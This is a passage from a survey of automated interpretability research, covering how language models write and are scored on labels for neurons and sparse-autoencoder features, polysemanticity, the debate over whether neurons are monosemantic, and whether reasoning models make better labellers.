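The neuron that activates on full stops may also make a capital letter more likely. Suppose each unit of activation raises the model's score for "The" by 0.3 and lowers its score for "the" by 0.2. An activation of 4 then raises the score of "The" relative to "the" by 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the odds of "The" over "the" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The label "full stops" could predict every activation correctly without indicating this effect.

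Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give a real example. One feature activates mainly on text about business and finance, but it makes words related to war more likely. Taken together, these facts suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers propose two ways to find a unit's effect:

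- VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final representation into word scores: w = W · LayerNorm(v). Here LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and w contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. The explainer reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens.
- TokenChange sets the unit's activation to a high value while the model reads 32 random passages. The explainer reads the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

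Neither method requires a search through large amounts of text. GPT-4o mini wrote all the new labels, including those based on activating text.

The researchers tested each label in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, which was of the same kind as the one for SAEExplainer, a judge used the label to pick which of three sets of texts was written with the unit amplified.

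Labels based on activating text did better on the input test, and labels based on effects did better on the output test. The gap ranged from a few percentage points to 30. Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, the combination beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each test. The main exception was the input test for Llama neurons, where Transluce's labels, which were selected for how well they predict activations, remained best.

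Joining the separate labels worked best on the output test. Giving the explainer all the raw data at once was usually better on the input test. Asking a language model to summarise the separate labels worked worse than either.

The two kinds of label often describe the same thing. One comparison covered 100 SAE features whose labels from activating text and from VocabProj had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for another 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

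Effect-based labels can also help find inputs for features that never activate on the available text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 such features, using the words that each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream (the model's main running representation), but only 9% of those from its neuron layers. Many of the successful prompts consisted of only a start-of-text marker and one other token.

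These methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may do badly on a feature that tracks a word's position in a sentence. VocabProj is also less reliable for units in early layers, because later layers can still transform what those units add.

### Labelling vision features by steering

Models that answer questions about images can describe the effect of a feature directly. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave such models a blank white image. They added an SAE feature's direction at every position in one layer of the image encoder, then asked the language model to describe what it saw. They compared this method with labels based on the five images that activated the feature most, and with a combined method that added the direction while the model processed those images.

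The table shows results for Gemma 3 and InternVL3, with heat maps marking the active regions of the five images. AUC works much as in CoSy. The overlap score is the IoU between the region where the feature is active and the region that another model marks as fitting the label.

| Source of the label | Gemma AUC | InternVL AUC | Gemma overlap | InternVL overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.211 | 0.220 |
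| Five activating images | 0.791 | 0.775 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.833 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

Labels from steering a blank image had lower AUCs than labels from the activating images, although they improved with larger language models. Steering clearly captured something about the features, since random directions gave much worse labels. Combining the two methods gave the highest AUC in both models, about 0.05 above the images alone. But it barely improved the overlap, and AUC on generated pictures can't show when a label is too narrow. So the gain is good evidence that the combined labels produce pictures that activate the feature, but weaker evidence that they cover everything the feature responds to.

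Steering is most useful when a feature responds to a background that appears with the same kind of object in every activating image. One feature responded to branches, but its activating images led to the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering produced a description of intertwined branches with berries. Of the 300 Gemma features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most, 125 received a label about the background from steering and a label about an animal from the heat-mapped images.

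The combined method reduced that number only to 116. Covering everything outside the active regions reduced it to 23 without any steering, but also lowered the AUC from 0.791 to 0.723. These counts use the steering label as the reference, so they can't measure how often steering itself was wrong.

### Separating the ways a label can fail

A single score doesn't reveal what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore score each label on four measures:

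- Clarity is high if text written from the label activates the unit differently from random text.
- Responsiveness is high if real passages that show the concept activate the unit differently from passages that don't.
- Purity is high if the passages with the strongest activations all show the concept.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

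Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, |2 · AUC − 1|, where the AUC compares texts with and without the concept. Because of the absolute value, a unit that is consistently less active on texts with the concept also gets a high score.

Different labeling mistakes produce different patterns of scores. One feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled "belt". The label scored low on clarity because most sentences about belts don't activate the feature, but high on responsiveness and purity because real passages with strong activations did mention a belt. Purity is low when a unit responds to several unrelated things and the label names only the main one. A label that is too broad lowers both responsiveness and purity.

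Faithfulness is

F = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that show the concept when the unit's activation is zero, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. For example, if the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit off and in 20% at the best setting, F is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18.

Puri and colleagues compared several kinds of label for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, including their own, Neuronpedia's, and labels made from the words that a feature promotes.

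| Source of the label | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text, their prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Activating text, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Promoted words | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Their prompt produced better labels than Neuronpedia's on the first three measures but not on faithfulness. Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from 0 to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 but left faithfulness at about 0.17. Evidently, a label can describe more accurately when a feature activates without better describing the feature's effect.

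Labels for ordinary neurons in the same model had an average faithfulness of only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the layer. These low scores are weak evidence that neuron labels are wrong about effects, and so only weak support for Huang and colleagues' earlier result, because the test made it harder for neurons to score well than for SAE features. The researchers set each SAE feature's activation to multiples of its highest observed value, but for a neuron they multiplied its existing activation, which changes very little if that activation is close to zero. The measure also counts only increases, so it misses neurons that suppress a concept.

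### Where the tests agree and clash

Across the audits, a high simulation score was a poor guide to a label's quality. Huang and colleagues tested only labels with high simulation scores and found a correlation of −0.1 between that score and F1. Among Transluce's labels, Puri and colleagues found that the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. Even so, Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey lists ten studies that evaluate labels by simulation and only three by intervention.

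The tests differ in how accurate they require a label to be. Suppose five sentences written from a label produce activations of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and five neutral sentences all produce 0. The label passes Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test because its average of 1 is higher than 0. Its precision is only 0.2 by Huang and colleagues' measure. The pass rate on the input test can therefore be high even when labels are wrong about most of the inputs they cover.

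Interchange interventions and steering also test different things. An interchange intervention uses an activation that the neuron had on another prompt, so it tests whether the model relies on that neuron in ordinary use. Steering often pushes a unit to values that are rare or never occur in the text where it is applied. It can show that a feature can make the model write about war, but not that the feature causes the model to mention war in an ordinary article about trade.

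## Neurons that respond to more than one concept

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For such a neuron, a prompt to name the concept that the positives share has no correct answer, because the positives don't all share one.

### One label for two concepts

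Suppose a neuron activates on 100 cats and 100 car fronts in a collection of 10,000 images. The cats produce activations between 8 and 10, and the cars between 4 and 6. If the researcher takes only images above 80% of the maximum, every positive example is a cat and the explainer will answer "cat". If the researcher samples from the whole range, the positive examples include both. An explainer limited to one short phrase may then answer with something like "familiar things seen from the front", which might be true of 2,000 images.

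| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Familiar things seen from the front | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Cat face or front of a car | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These scores count any activation as a response. A test limited to strong activations would give "cat" a perfect score, so a researcher could easily accept that label and never learn that the neuron also responds to cars. Adding near misses, such as photographs of dogs and bicycles, would rule out the vague label, but no ordinary noun covers cats and cars while excluding dogs and bicycles. The only correct label uses "or", and some researchers, including Paulo and colleagues, instruct the explainer not to list alternatives.

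### Labels that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of English text.

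The cat-and-car neuron would likewise look like a cat neuron in a collection of pet photographs and a car neuron in a collection of street photographs. Testing the label on held-out images from the same collection would not reveal the mistake. Shone and Dunlap list this dependence on the dataset as one of the reasons researchers moved away from studying neurons. Drawing positives from several very different sources partly fixes the problem, but it also makes it more likely that no single label will fit them all.

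### Giving a neuron several labels

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of labels vary from neuron to neuron. Their method has five steps:

1. A program collects the texts that activate the neuron most, from chatbot conversations and general web text.
2. A language model writes one broad description that keeps every plausible cue.
3. A language model splits the description into separate conditions, each specific enough to be proved wrong.
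4. A program converts the conditions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones. Each group counts as one concept.
5. For each group, a language model revises a representative label over about five rounds, using the scores of its earlier attempts. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out text.

Liu and colleagues tested neurons from four layers in each of three open models. The table gives averages over the layers.

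| Subject model | Concepts per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Revision raised the score in all twelve layers, but this comparison doesn't test whether several labels are better than one, because both versions used the same groups. The number of concepts is also hard to interpret, since the method groups phrases from a description rather than the texts that activate the neuron. Liu and colleagues describe a neuron with one group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Both could apply to the same words, such as "because of". Some of the five or so concepts per Llama neuron may therefore be different descriptions of one pattern.

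PRISM, a 2025 method by Laura Kopf and others, groups the texts that activate a neuron by meaning and then has a language model label each group separately, so the examples in each prompt are more likely to share a concept. It also measures how much a neuron's labels differ. Kopf and her co-authors report that PRISM's descriptions are more accurate than those of existing methods.

Grouping the texts first, as PRISM does, helps keep concepts from being left out. In NeuronScope, if the broad description in step 2 omits the cars, no later step is designed to add them back. In PRISM, texts about cars would form their own group and get their own label. But grouping by subject can separate texts that activate the neuron for the same reason. For example, a neuron that responds to apologies might get one label for business letters and another for family quarrels.

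### One concept spread over several neurons

A concept can also involve several neurons, none of which represents it alone. A small calculation shows how this can happen together with polysemanticity. Let c be the amount of "cat" in an image and r the amount of "car", and suppose two neurons have the activations

n₁ = 0.6c + 0.8r

n₂ = 0.8c − 0.6r

Let c be the amount of "cat" in an image and r the amount of a second concept. An image with c = 10 and r = 0 gives activations n₁ = 6 and n₂ = 8, while an image with c = 0 and r = 10 gives n₁ = 8 and n₂ = −6. Neuron 1 responds to both concepts, so its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. But 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ equals c exactly, so a later layer can recover the amount of "cat" by combining the two neurons.

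This network has as many neurons as concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses cases of this kind to distinguish polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, one possible explanation for it. Under superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions almost at right angles to each other. The concepts then interfere with each other slightly, and no combination of neurons recovers all of them exactly. Researchers use SAEs to address this possibility.

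Dalal and colleagues expected individual neurons to react to various things, and groups of neurons that activate together to carry more specific information. In the Kansas State data, for example, neurons 3 and 50 both respond to pillows. With a cut-off of 20% of the maximum activation, their non-target rates were 28.2% and 24.2%. Requiring both neurons to pass the cut-off reduced the rate to 9.6%, while the target rate stayed near 98%.

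If the two neurons responded independently to images without pillows, about 6.8% of those images would activate both (0.282 × 0.242). The real figure is higher, perhaps because things often found near pillows, such as beds and sofas, activate both neurons. Even so, if one image in ten shows a pillow, precision rises from about 30% with either neuron alone to 53% with both. This assumes that the target rate also holds at the 20% cut-off, which is uncertain because Dalal and colleagues' listed target rates count any activation above zero.

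Other evidence suggests that single neurons can be the wrong unit for explaining a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Principal components are the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components reflected the network's function more completely than those based on neurons and were easier to understand.

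When a concept is spread over many neurons, each neuron's label can still be meaningful. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Each neuron can then have a correct label even though no label names the fact itself.

### The argument that neurons are cleaner than they looked

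In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the main evidence for polysemanticity. He had helped produce some of that evidence when he worked on the InceptionV1 studies and started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons. By that project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

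A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. This is far higher than the earlier estimate. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern during training, then extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection makes sense to someone who has followed the neuron through training, but an explainer that reads only the final activating texts would have difficulty naming what they share. A neuron can therefore be clean in Cammarata's sense and still need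 more than one label.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, rather than to mixtures of unrelated ones. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still hard to interpret. These results are good evidence that the problem in the original's late layers was avoidable, but they don't make older networks any easier to label.

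The neuron that responds to both cats and cars may be responding to a V shape found in both, according to the summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). If so, a V shape in a picture with neither a cat nor a car should also activate it. The correct label would then be the V shape, which an explainer is unlikely to mention when given photographs of cats and cars.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, followed in November with a technical paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

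A label that covers only strong activations is less of a problem if weak ones matter little, but a labelling prompt includes only a small fraction of the strong ones. If the top 3% of activations count as strong, 10 million tokens yield 300,000 strong activations, while a prompt typically contains a few dozen examples from the very top. A second concept could be common among those 300,000 and absent from the prompt.

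Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons cause each neuron to activate and which later ones use its output, and grouped these pathways into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one with far more causal influence than the rest. There were exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

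AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A language model that read a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. However, the comparison passages were random text, which rarely reveals when a description is too broad. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, which is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

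### Positive and negative activations

Many labelling methods look only at the highest activations, which can miss half of what a neuron does. In Llama and Qwen models, each neuron's activation a is the product of two numbers calculated from the same input x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are two sets of weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so g · x works as a gate. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, and u · x values of 2 and −2 give activations of about 5.7 and −5.7. If g · x is −5, the same u · x values give activations within 0.07 of zero.

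A strong negative activation pushes a neuron's effect on the output in the opposite direction to a strong positive one. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer. They report that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so an explainer that received only the highest activations would miss the cases where the neuron adds "John".

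Counting poles separately also changes what the 90% figure means. If 90% of poles respond mainly to one concept and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will do so in about 81% of neurons (0.9²). Even those neurons may need two labels, one for each sign. Transluce already labels Llama's neurons this way.

### What counts as one concept

Much of the disagreement depends on how researchers define a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria they use. Some require that a unit's activating inputs be coherent, that it detect a concept reliably, or that a short description fit it. Others require that it have a single causal role, or that it can't be split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron fails if its activating texts must concern one subject, but passes if it must have one effect on the output.

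Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) judged neurons mainly by their effect. They used the J-lens, a tool for reading a neuron's output direction as words, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

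The condition "at once" matters because a neuron that adds something useful for cats in one image and for cars in another could pass this test every time. The 1% figure therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to one concept, but it does suggest that a label based on a neuron's effect may need fewer alternatives than one based on its inputs.

Different definitions may also explain why Liu and colleagues found more than two concepts per neuron in one Qwen model while Cammarata found one main job for most poles in another. Liu and colleagues counted groups of conditions in a description, whereas Cammarata counts related offshoots as part of one job. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on the cutoffs chosen for related concepts and weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He regards his figure as a rough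 guide and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

### Objections and unfinished tests

Before these results, most interpretability researchers assumed that neurons were polysemantic, and many still do. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson stated in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation, depending on the context. Like Shone and Dunlap's work, their paper came from Anthropic.

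Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to agree with Cammarata. The residual stream, which carries information between layers, needs compression much more than the neurons do. Superposition in both places would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. However, this argument is only about superposition, and the two-neuron calculation above shows that neurons can mix concepts without it.

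Others think the conclusions of Cammarata's essay go too far, and *Media Monitor* relays two of their criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His estimate could be right even if each neuron responded to only one concept, because knowing what each part responds to is far from knowing how millions of parts work together.

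In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire papers by pointing out that interpretability is supposed to explain problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron with one mode on ordinary text could have another on the unusual prompts where such behaviour appears, much as BERT's neurons seemed to change concept between datasets. An average rise of 2.9% in prediction error could also hide a large effect on a few rare inputs.

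The most detailed challenge so far concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if the labels were accurate, a person who wanted to follow one prediction of the largest model through its neurons would have to read a lot of them.

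The same study found that expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons responded to few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router sent them. When a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

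None of this directly tests whether 90% of poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test this. Outside researchers can now examine neurons from Neuronpedia, which announced a release in November 2026 with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have no explanation.

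## Reasoning models and general models as labellers

Most published neuron labels come from general models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, which begin their answer almost at once. Reasoning models write out long working first, which could include comparing several possible labels with every positive and negative example in the prompt. Nobody knows yet whether this produces better labels, because there appears to be no published study comparing the two kinds of model on the same examples of the same neurons or SAE features.

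Two studies used labels from both reasoning and general models, but neither isolates the effect of reasoning. In He and colleagues' tests of SAEExplainer, labels by GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored higher than labels by GPT-4o mini. But GPT-5 is also much more capable in other ways, and the GPT-4o mini labels were existing ones from Neuronpedia, so the prompts and examples probably differed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, but compared each model's revised labels only with its first ones.

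### Stronger explainers

Labels tend to improve when a more capable model writes them. More capable models usually differ from weaker ones in size, knowledge and training, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning in particular. OpenAI found in 2023 that the average score of labels for GPT-2 XL neurons rose with the capability of the model writing them, although GPT-4's labels were still worse than human ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow.

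Paulo and colleagues also got higher scores from larger explainers, but labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to a person's labels. They acknowledge that Claude might have done better with a prompt designed for it. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 and $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

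Even a difference between two generations of model can be hard to detect. Chen compared labels by GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo for the same 49 features, using correlation scores from Jev. On Neuronpedia's stored passages, the newer model's labels scored 0.098 higher on average and were better for 32 of the features (p = 0.044). On newly cut passages, they scored 0.062 higher on average and were better for 30 (p = 0.15). Neither difference is significant after correction for multiple tests.

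Ferrando and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on how model size affects label quality. They had Gemma 3 describe a blank image while they steered a vision feature, and varied only the language model, from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. The labels improved with each increase in size, both in AUC and in how strongly generated pictures activated the feature. Long reasoning may help less with this method, though, because the explainer describes what it seems to see and doesn't have to compare examples.

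Comparing examples matters more in the experiment by Bouanani and colleagues, where near misses helped a 38-billion-parameter explainer most. This result is only weak evidence that stronger models make better use of negative examples, because the largest of six models' gains could be partly luck.

Bouanani and colleagues switched from InternVL to a reasoning model, GPT-5.2, to label the skin-lesion features, but they didn't report scores for InternVL's labels on those features or run GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off. Any advantage may have come from greater knowledge of dermatology rather than from reasoning.

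### Prompting a general model to work step by step

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a general model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Paulo and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. They prompted it to list up to five of the marked words, look for a pattern in them, note what the texts had in common, and then form a hypothesis. A worked example also showed the model checking for missed patterns. It first identified a set of phrases as common idioms, then noticed that they all conveyed positive sentiment.

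The extra steps made almost no difference. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with or without them, and the median detection score was 0.73 with them and 0.74 without. The embedding score, which uses a small model to rank passages by how similar they are to the label, fell from 0.68 to 0.65. The paper's appendix describes the effect as a slight increase, but the published medians don't show one. Because the steps also made labelling much slower, Paulo and colleagues left them out of their main experiments.

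This is good evidence against adding such a script to that prompt, but weak evidence about reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models to decide what to check and when to start again, whereas Llama was following a fixed list of steps. The prompt also contained only positives, so Llama had no negatives to help it rule out a label. The test used randomly chosen inactive passages, which rarely expose a label that is too broad, so the scores might barely have changed even if the extra steps had corrected such labels.

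### How much the explainer affects the score

Van der Ben and colleagues attributed only 5–11% of the variation in scores to the explainer, but they compared two general models, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, that turned out to be about equally good. For the Pythia features, the two models' average simulation scores were 0.740 and 0.753, and their average detection scores were 0.643 and 0.637. A comparison between a weak and a strong explainer could give a much larger share.

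Models with similar average scores can also differ on individual features. The two models' labels for the same Pythia feature averaged 0.85 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.94 for paraphrases of a single label. van der Ben and colleagues found that researchers using different explainers would get similar average detection scores but disagree substantially about which features were the most interpretable.

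The random draw of examples often affected scores much more than the choice of explainer did. If each explainer received its own random examples, this noise could easily hide a real difference between the explainers.

### Finding hidden rules

Tests of inductive reasoning are less directly related to neuron labelling. A model receives examples that follow a hidden rule and has to work it out. The researchers wrote the rule, so they know the correct answer, which they rarely do for a neuron.

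*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle. In ACRE, it had to work out which objects set off a machine, given some groups of objects that did and some that didn't. This is close to concept induction, with the machine in place of the neuron. In MiniSCAN, it had to translate invented commands into sequences of symbols. In List Functions, it had to infer hidden operations on lists, such as "select the first item", and in MiniARC, transformations of small coloured grids.

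GPT-4 proposed rules, and a program applied each one to the given examples and counted how many the rule got right. If the best rule made mistakes, GPT-4 received them as feedback and proposed new rules. In another version, GPT-4 applied and checked the rules itself. The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which the final answers were right for every unseen example.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
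|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule, no revision | 45 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| Five rules per round, up to three rounds, program checks | 59 | 85 | 61 | 15 |
| Five rules per round, up to three rounds, GPT-4 checks | 32 | 0 | 52 | 9 |

GPT-4 was much better at proposing rules than at applying them. The share of MiniSCAN puzzles it solved fell from more than 80% to almost zero when it had to apply the rules it had already found. Qiu and colleagues also found that small changes to the examples could disrupt its answers, and that its rules were often wordier than the ones people wrote.

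An explainer that reasons at length in a single reply has to judge for itself whether a label fits each example, which resembles the version in which GPT-4 checked its own rules. An iterative method that measures the neuron's real activations resembles the version that used a program. The comparison exaggerates the problem for labelling, because deciding whether a photograph shows an open umbrella is much easier than applying MiniSCAN's grammar rules, some of which are recursive. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and models have since become far better at following rules over many steps.

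*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and general models. It gave eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked for the rules. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as a chess piece moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. The four reasoning models did worse than the four general models on the invented rules in all four games. For one invented chess rule, general models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

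The gap is large, but most of the pairs were poorly matched in size. Jin and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They similarly compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-Max, and Grok-3-Mini with Grok-2. Size is less likely to explain o3's poor results against GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged whether each proposed rule matched the true one and could have favoured its own answers, though this wouldn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 did well too. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current reasoning models may do much better.

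Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how long working can go wrong. At each step, the model asks itself a sub-question and uses the answer to update its belief. The error e after step k is

e_k = (1 − γα) · e_(k−1) − γε

Here γ is the weight the model gives the new answer, and ε is random error in that answer. α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the sub-question is aimed. A negative α means the sub-question leads away from the truth.

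Suppose the average squared error starts at 1, γ is 0.5 and ε has a variance of 0.1. Four well-aimed steps (α = 1) reduce the error to 0.04, and two misdirected steps (α = −0.5) then raise it to 0.15. Jin and colleagues derive from their equation a best length for the reasoning, beyond which more steps increase the error. But if the steps are equally good on average throughout, the error in the equation only falls or only rises. For the best length to be in the middle, later steps must be worse than earlier ones. That may happen in practice, but it doesn't follow from the equation.

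Guiding how the model divides up the task, solves each part and summarises the result reportedly improved accuracy without retraining. This suggests that the structure of its reasoning partly caused its errors.

### Why long working might help or hurt

The best argument for reasoning models is that they can use the negatives systematically. An explainer that answers at once may label the neuron "rain" because every positive shows rain. One that reasons at length can test "rain" against the negatives showing people in raincoats, reject it, and then try "umbrella" and "open umbrella". OpenAI raised its scores in a similar way in 2023 by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to a label and then revise it. However, those revisions used the neuron's measured activations on the counterexamples, which a model working only from the prompt doesn't have.

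The prompts of Bouanani and colleagues contain nine positives and nine near misses, so checking a label against every example takes 18 judgements. If each judgement is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the correct label passes all 18 only 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). Allowing one apparent mismatch raises this to 77%. A model that rejects any label with a single mismatch would therefore often discard the right one, unless its judgements were nearly perfect.

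A model that considers more labels is also more likely to find a wrong one that fits by accident. Suppose one in a hundred wrong descriptions fits every example in the prompt. The chance of finding at least one is 5% for a model that considers five wrong descriptions and 63% for a model that considers 100. Such a description is likely to be over-specific, such as "people with dark umbrellas on wet pavements". It would have high precision but low recall, because the neuron also responds to colourful umbrellas and umbrellas on the beach.

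Qiu and colleagues found a possible case of this on MiniSCAN. GPT-4 solved 95% of the puzzles when it proposed one rule per round, but only 85% when it proposed five and the program kept the one that best fit the given examples. They suggest that this selection may have favoured rules that did less well on new examples.

Reasoning also costs more. Suppose a labelling prompt has 2,000 tokens, a direct reply has 50 and a reply with long reasoning has 3,050. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the reasoned label costs almost eight times as much as the direct one.

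The same money could instead pay for several direct labels and a test to choose between them. Paulo and colleagues count about 19,600 input tokens and 249 output tokens for fuzzing on 100 passages, so ten passages would use about a tenth of that. At the prices assumed above, the cost of one reasoned label would cover six direct labels and a ten-passage test of each, provided that the prompt is paid for only once and the scorer is priced at the same rates. This could work well, since Transluce found that labels from the same general model can vary enormously in quality.

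### A fair test

The simplest fair comparison of reasoning and general models would run one model with its thinking mode on and off, so that size and knowledge stay the same. Another option is to compare two closely related models. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), which tests whether models infer simple rules about fictional worlds, includes one such pair, Llama 3 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a Llama model of the same size.

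The versions with and without thinking should label the same randomly chosen neurons from the same positives. Each version should label every neuron twice, once with near misses in the prompt and once without, to test whether any benefit of thinking comes from checking negatives. If thinking helps only when the prompt includes near misses, the benefit probably comes from that checking. The version without thinking should also produce another set of labels, using the money saved to generate several labels for each neuron and select the best.

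Some details could decide the result:

- **Prompts:** Each version needs the same amount of prompt development, since a prompt designed for one could put the other at a disadvantage.
- **Label length:** Paulo and colleagues point out that current scores take no account of length. A limit such as the four words that Bouanani and colleagues allowed would stop one version from gaining points by writing longer labels.
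- **Scorer:** A third model should score all the labels without knowing which version wrote them. In the comparison by van der Ben and colleagues, Gemini Flash scored its own labels as well as GPT-4o mini's.
- **Test examples:** These should be new and the same for every label. They should include weak activations and near misses, with precision and recall reported separately, because an over-specific label may lose recall while its precision rises.
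- **Repeats:** A model may give a different label each time, so the researchers should average the scores of several labels per neuron.

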